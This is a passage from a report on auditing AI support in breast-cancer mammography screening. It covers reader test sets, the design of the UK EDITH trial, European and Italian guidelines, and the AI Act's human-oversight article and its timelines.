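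The early warning is based on cancers found among examinations the software passed. It needs more data because it leaves out the cancers that nobody found. With the original inputs, detecting the fall from 50% to 40% would take about a million screens in each group, so the warning is useful mainly for noticing a large loss early.

### What test sets can and cannot replace

British readers already take a regular test called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening). According to Imaging Technology News, each test consists of 60 challenging examinations from the national programme, with normal, benign and abnormal findings. A similar set could include 20 cancers that the current software misses. Readers would assess the set with and without the software's output, in random order and some weeks apart. The results would be ready in a month or two instead of several years.

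Test sets are the only practical way to check readers after every update, because updates come too often to count interval cancers each time. The programme can also run each new version on stored mammograms with known outcomes before anyone uses it. This requires no readers and shows whether the software now misses different cancers. If it does, the test set must change too, because a set containing only cancers that the old version missed would include some that the new version marks and would lack those it newly misses.

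A test set cannot measure how often readers miss cancers in ordinary work, and the comparison by Evans and colleagues suggested that they may miss more there. Readers also see cancers that the software missed far more often in a test than in screening, so they may stop trusting its output. If 50 readers each judge the same 20 cancers that the software missed, the test yields 1,000 decisions but covers only 20 cancers, which may not be typical.

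A programme could instead mix these cases into its normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did, so that readers work at their usual pace and expect cancer to be rare. Readers would have to agree to this in general beforehand, and the programme would need a reliable way to keep the planted cases out of the recall system. It would still not learn how many such cancers occur in its own population, so it would still need the live audit, even if that audit can only pool results over several versions.

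### What British authorities ask for

The UK National Screening Committee (2023), which advises the UK's governments on screening, invited researchers to apply to lead a prospective evaluation of AI in breast screening. The large British trial described in the previous section is called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). Its entry in a public trial register, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes the design.

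EDITH will randomly assign clinic days, and so the 660,000 women who attend on them, to three equal groups:

- In the control group, two people read each mammogram.
- In the second-reader group, the software replaces one of them and checks the images after the remaining reader has looked at them.
- In the triage group, the software goes first. One person reads the mammograms with a low score and two read those with a high score, and all of them can know the software's result. Mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration.

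Each centre will use all three arrangements with one software product, which the investigators will assign at random. If the software cannot read a mammogram, two people will read it, but the woman will still count in her original group. The results will therefore show how each arrangement would perform in a real service.

The main outcomes are the detection rate and the recall rate. The investigators consider detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women worthwhile, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Interval cancers over three years are a secondary outcome. With three groups instead of two, each will have about 660 interval cancers. This gives the trial about a three in five chance of confirming a true 12% reduction, compared with the four in five estimated earlier for a trial with two equal groups.

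EDITH could supply much of the audit described here. The first reader in the second-reader group decides before the software does, while the reader in the triage group can know the software's result. Comparing how many of the cancers missed by the software each reader found would measure the software's influence. The randomly assigned groups have 220,000 women each, slightly fewer than the 254,000 needed to detect a fall of a fifth under the less favourable assumption about software misses.

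The registered outcomes do not include this comparison. The closest is "reader behaviour and performance", which the investigators plan to study in relation to the software product, its threshold, batch length, and the reader's experience. They also aim to develop a surveillance method in case the software is adopted nationally, and that method could include the comparison.

### European guidelines and national decisions

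The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest double reading over single reading. They also suggest adding AI support to double reading, but suggest against single reading with AI support. Both AI recommendations are conditional and rest on very low-certainty evidence. The Commission's *Working groups* dates the decision on them to July 2023, two and a half years before MASAI's interval cancer results were reported.

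Italy adopted its own non-binding guidelines at the end of 2025. They suggest using AI to select which mammograms need two readers, a first in Europe according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*, and advise against replacing the second reader with software. In effect, they favour the arrangement with better trial evidence over the one that is easier to audit. Paola Mantellini, who coordinates Italy's National Screening Observatory, urges services to monitor the software's accuracy in their own setting. That is good advice, but accurate software can still make readers less careful, and checking the software alone would not reveal this.

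In *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) present the European Society of Breast Imaging's advice to treat AI as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may always overrule. But permission to overrule does not help readers who have stopped looking for what the software misses. Only records of readers' decisions can show how often they overrule it.

### The AI Act's article on human oversight

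The legal rule closest to the problem is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. They cover software that European device law requires an outside body to assess. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* adds that the European Commission must decide by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, and limit the Act's overlapping requirements there. The final duties for mammography software may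 therefore be narrower than those in the Act's current text.

Software already on the market may be exempt from the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems for longer. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that such software need not comply unless the manufacturer significantly modifies it, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by a 2030 deadline. When products that change several times a year must comply will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

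Hovda and colleagues point out that the Act's requirement for oversight still needs defining, and that the definition might one day allow software alone to read low-risk mammograms. Article 14 sets no target for how many of the software's errors a person must catch. A manufacturer could warn readers about automation bias and let them override the software's output, yet still not know whether readers find the cancers the software misses.

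Neither these guidelines nor Article 14 requires a programme to compare its readers' sensitivity with and without the software's output on cancers the software misses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* lists interval cancers and the interaction between people and software among the topics that still lack evidence, and in RSNA's *AI as a Second Reader in Mammography*, Danish researchers call for studies of how software affects radiologists' decisions. Until an authority requires the comparison, a programme that wants it will have to write it into its contract with the software's supplier, because steps 1 to 4 depend on what the workstation can record and hide.
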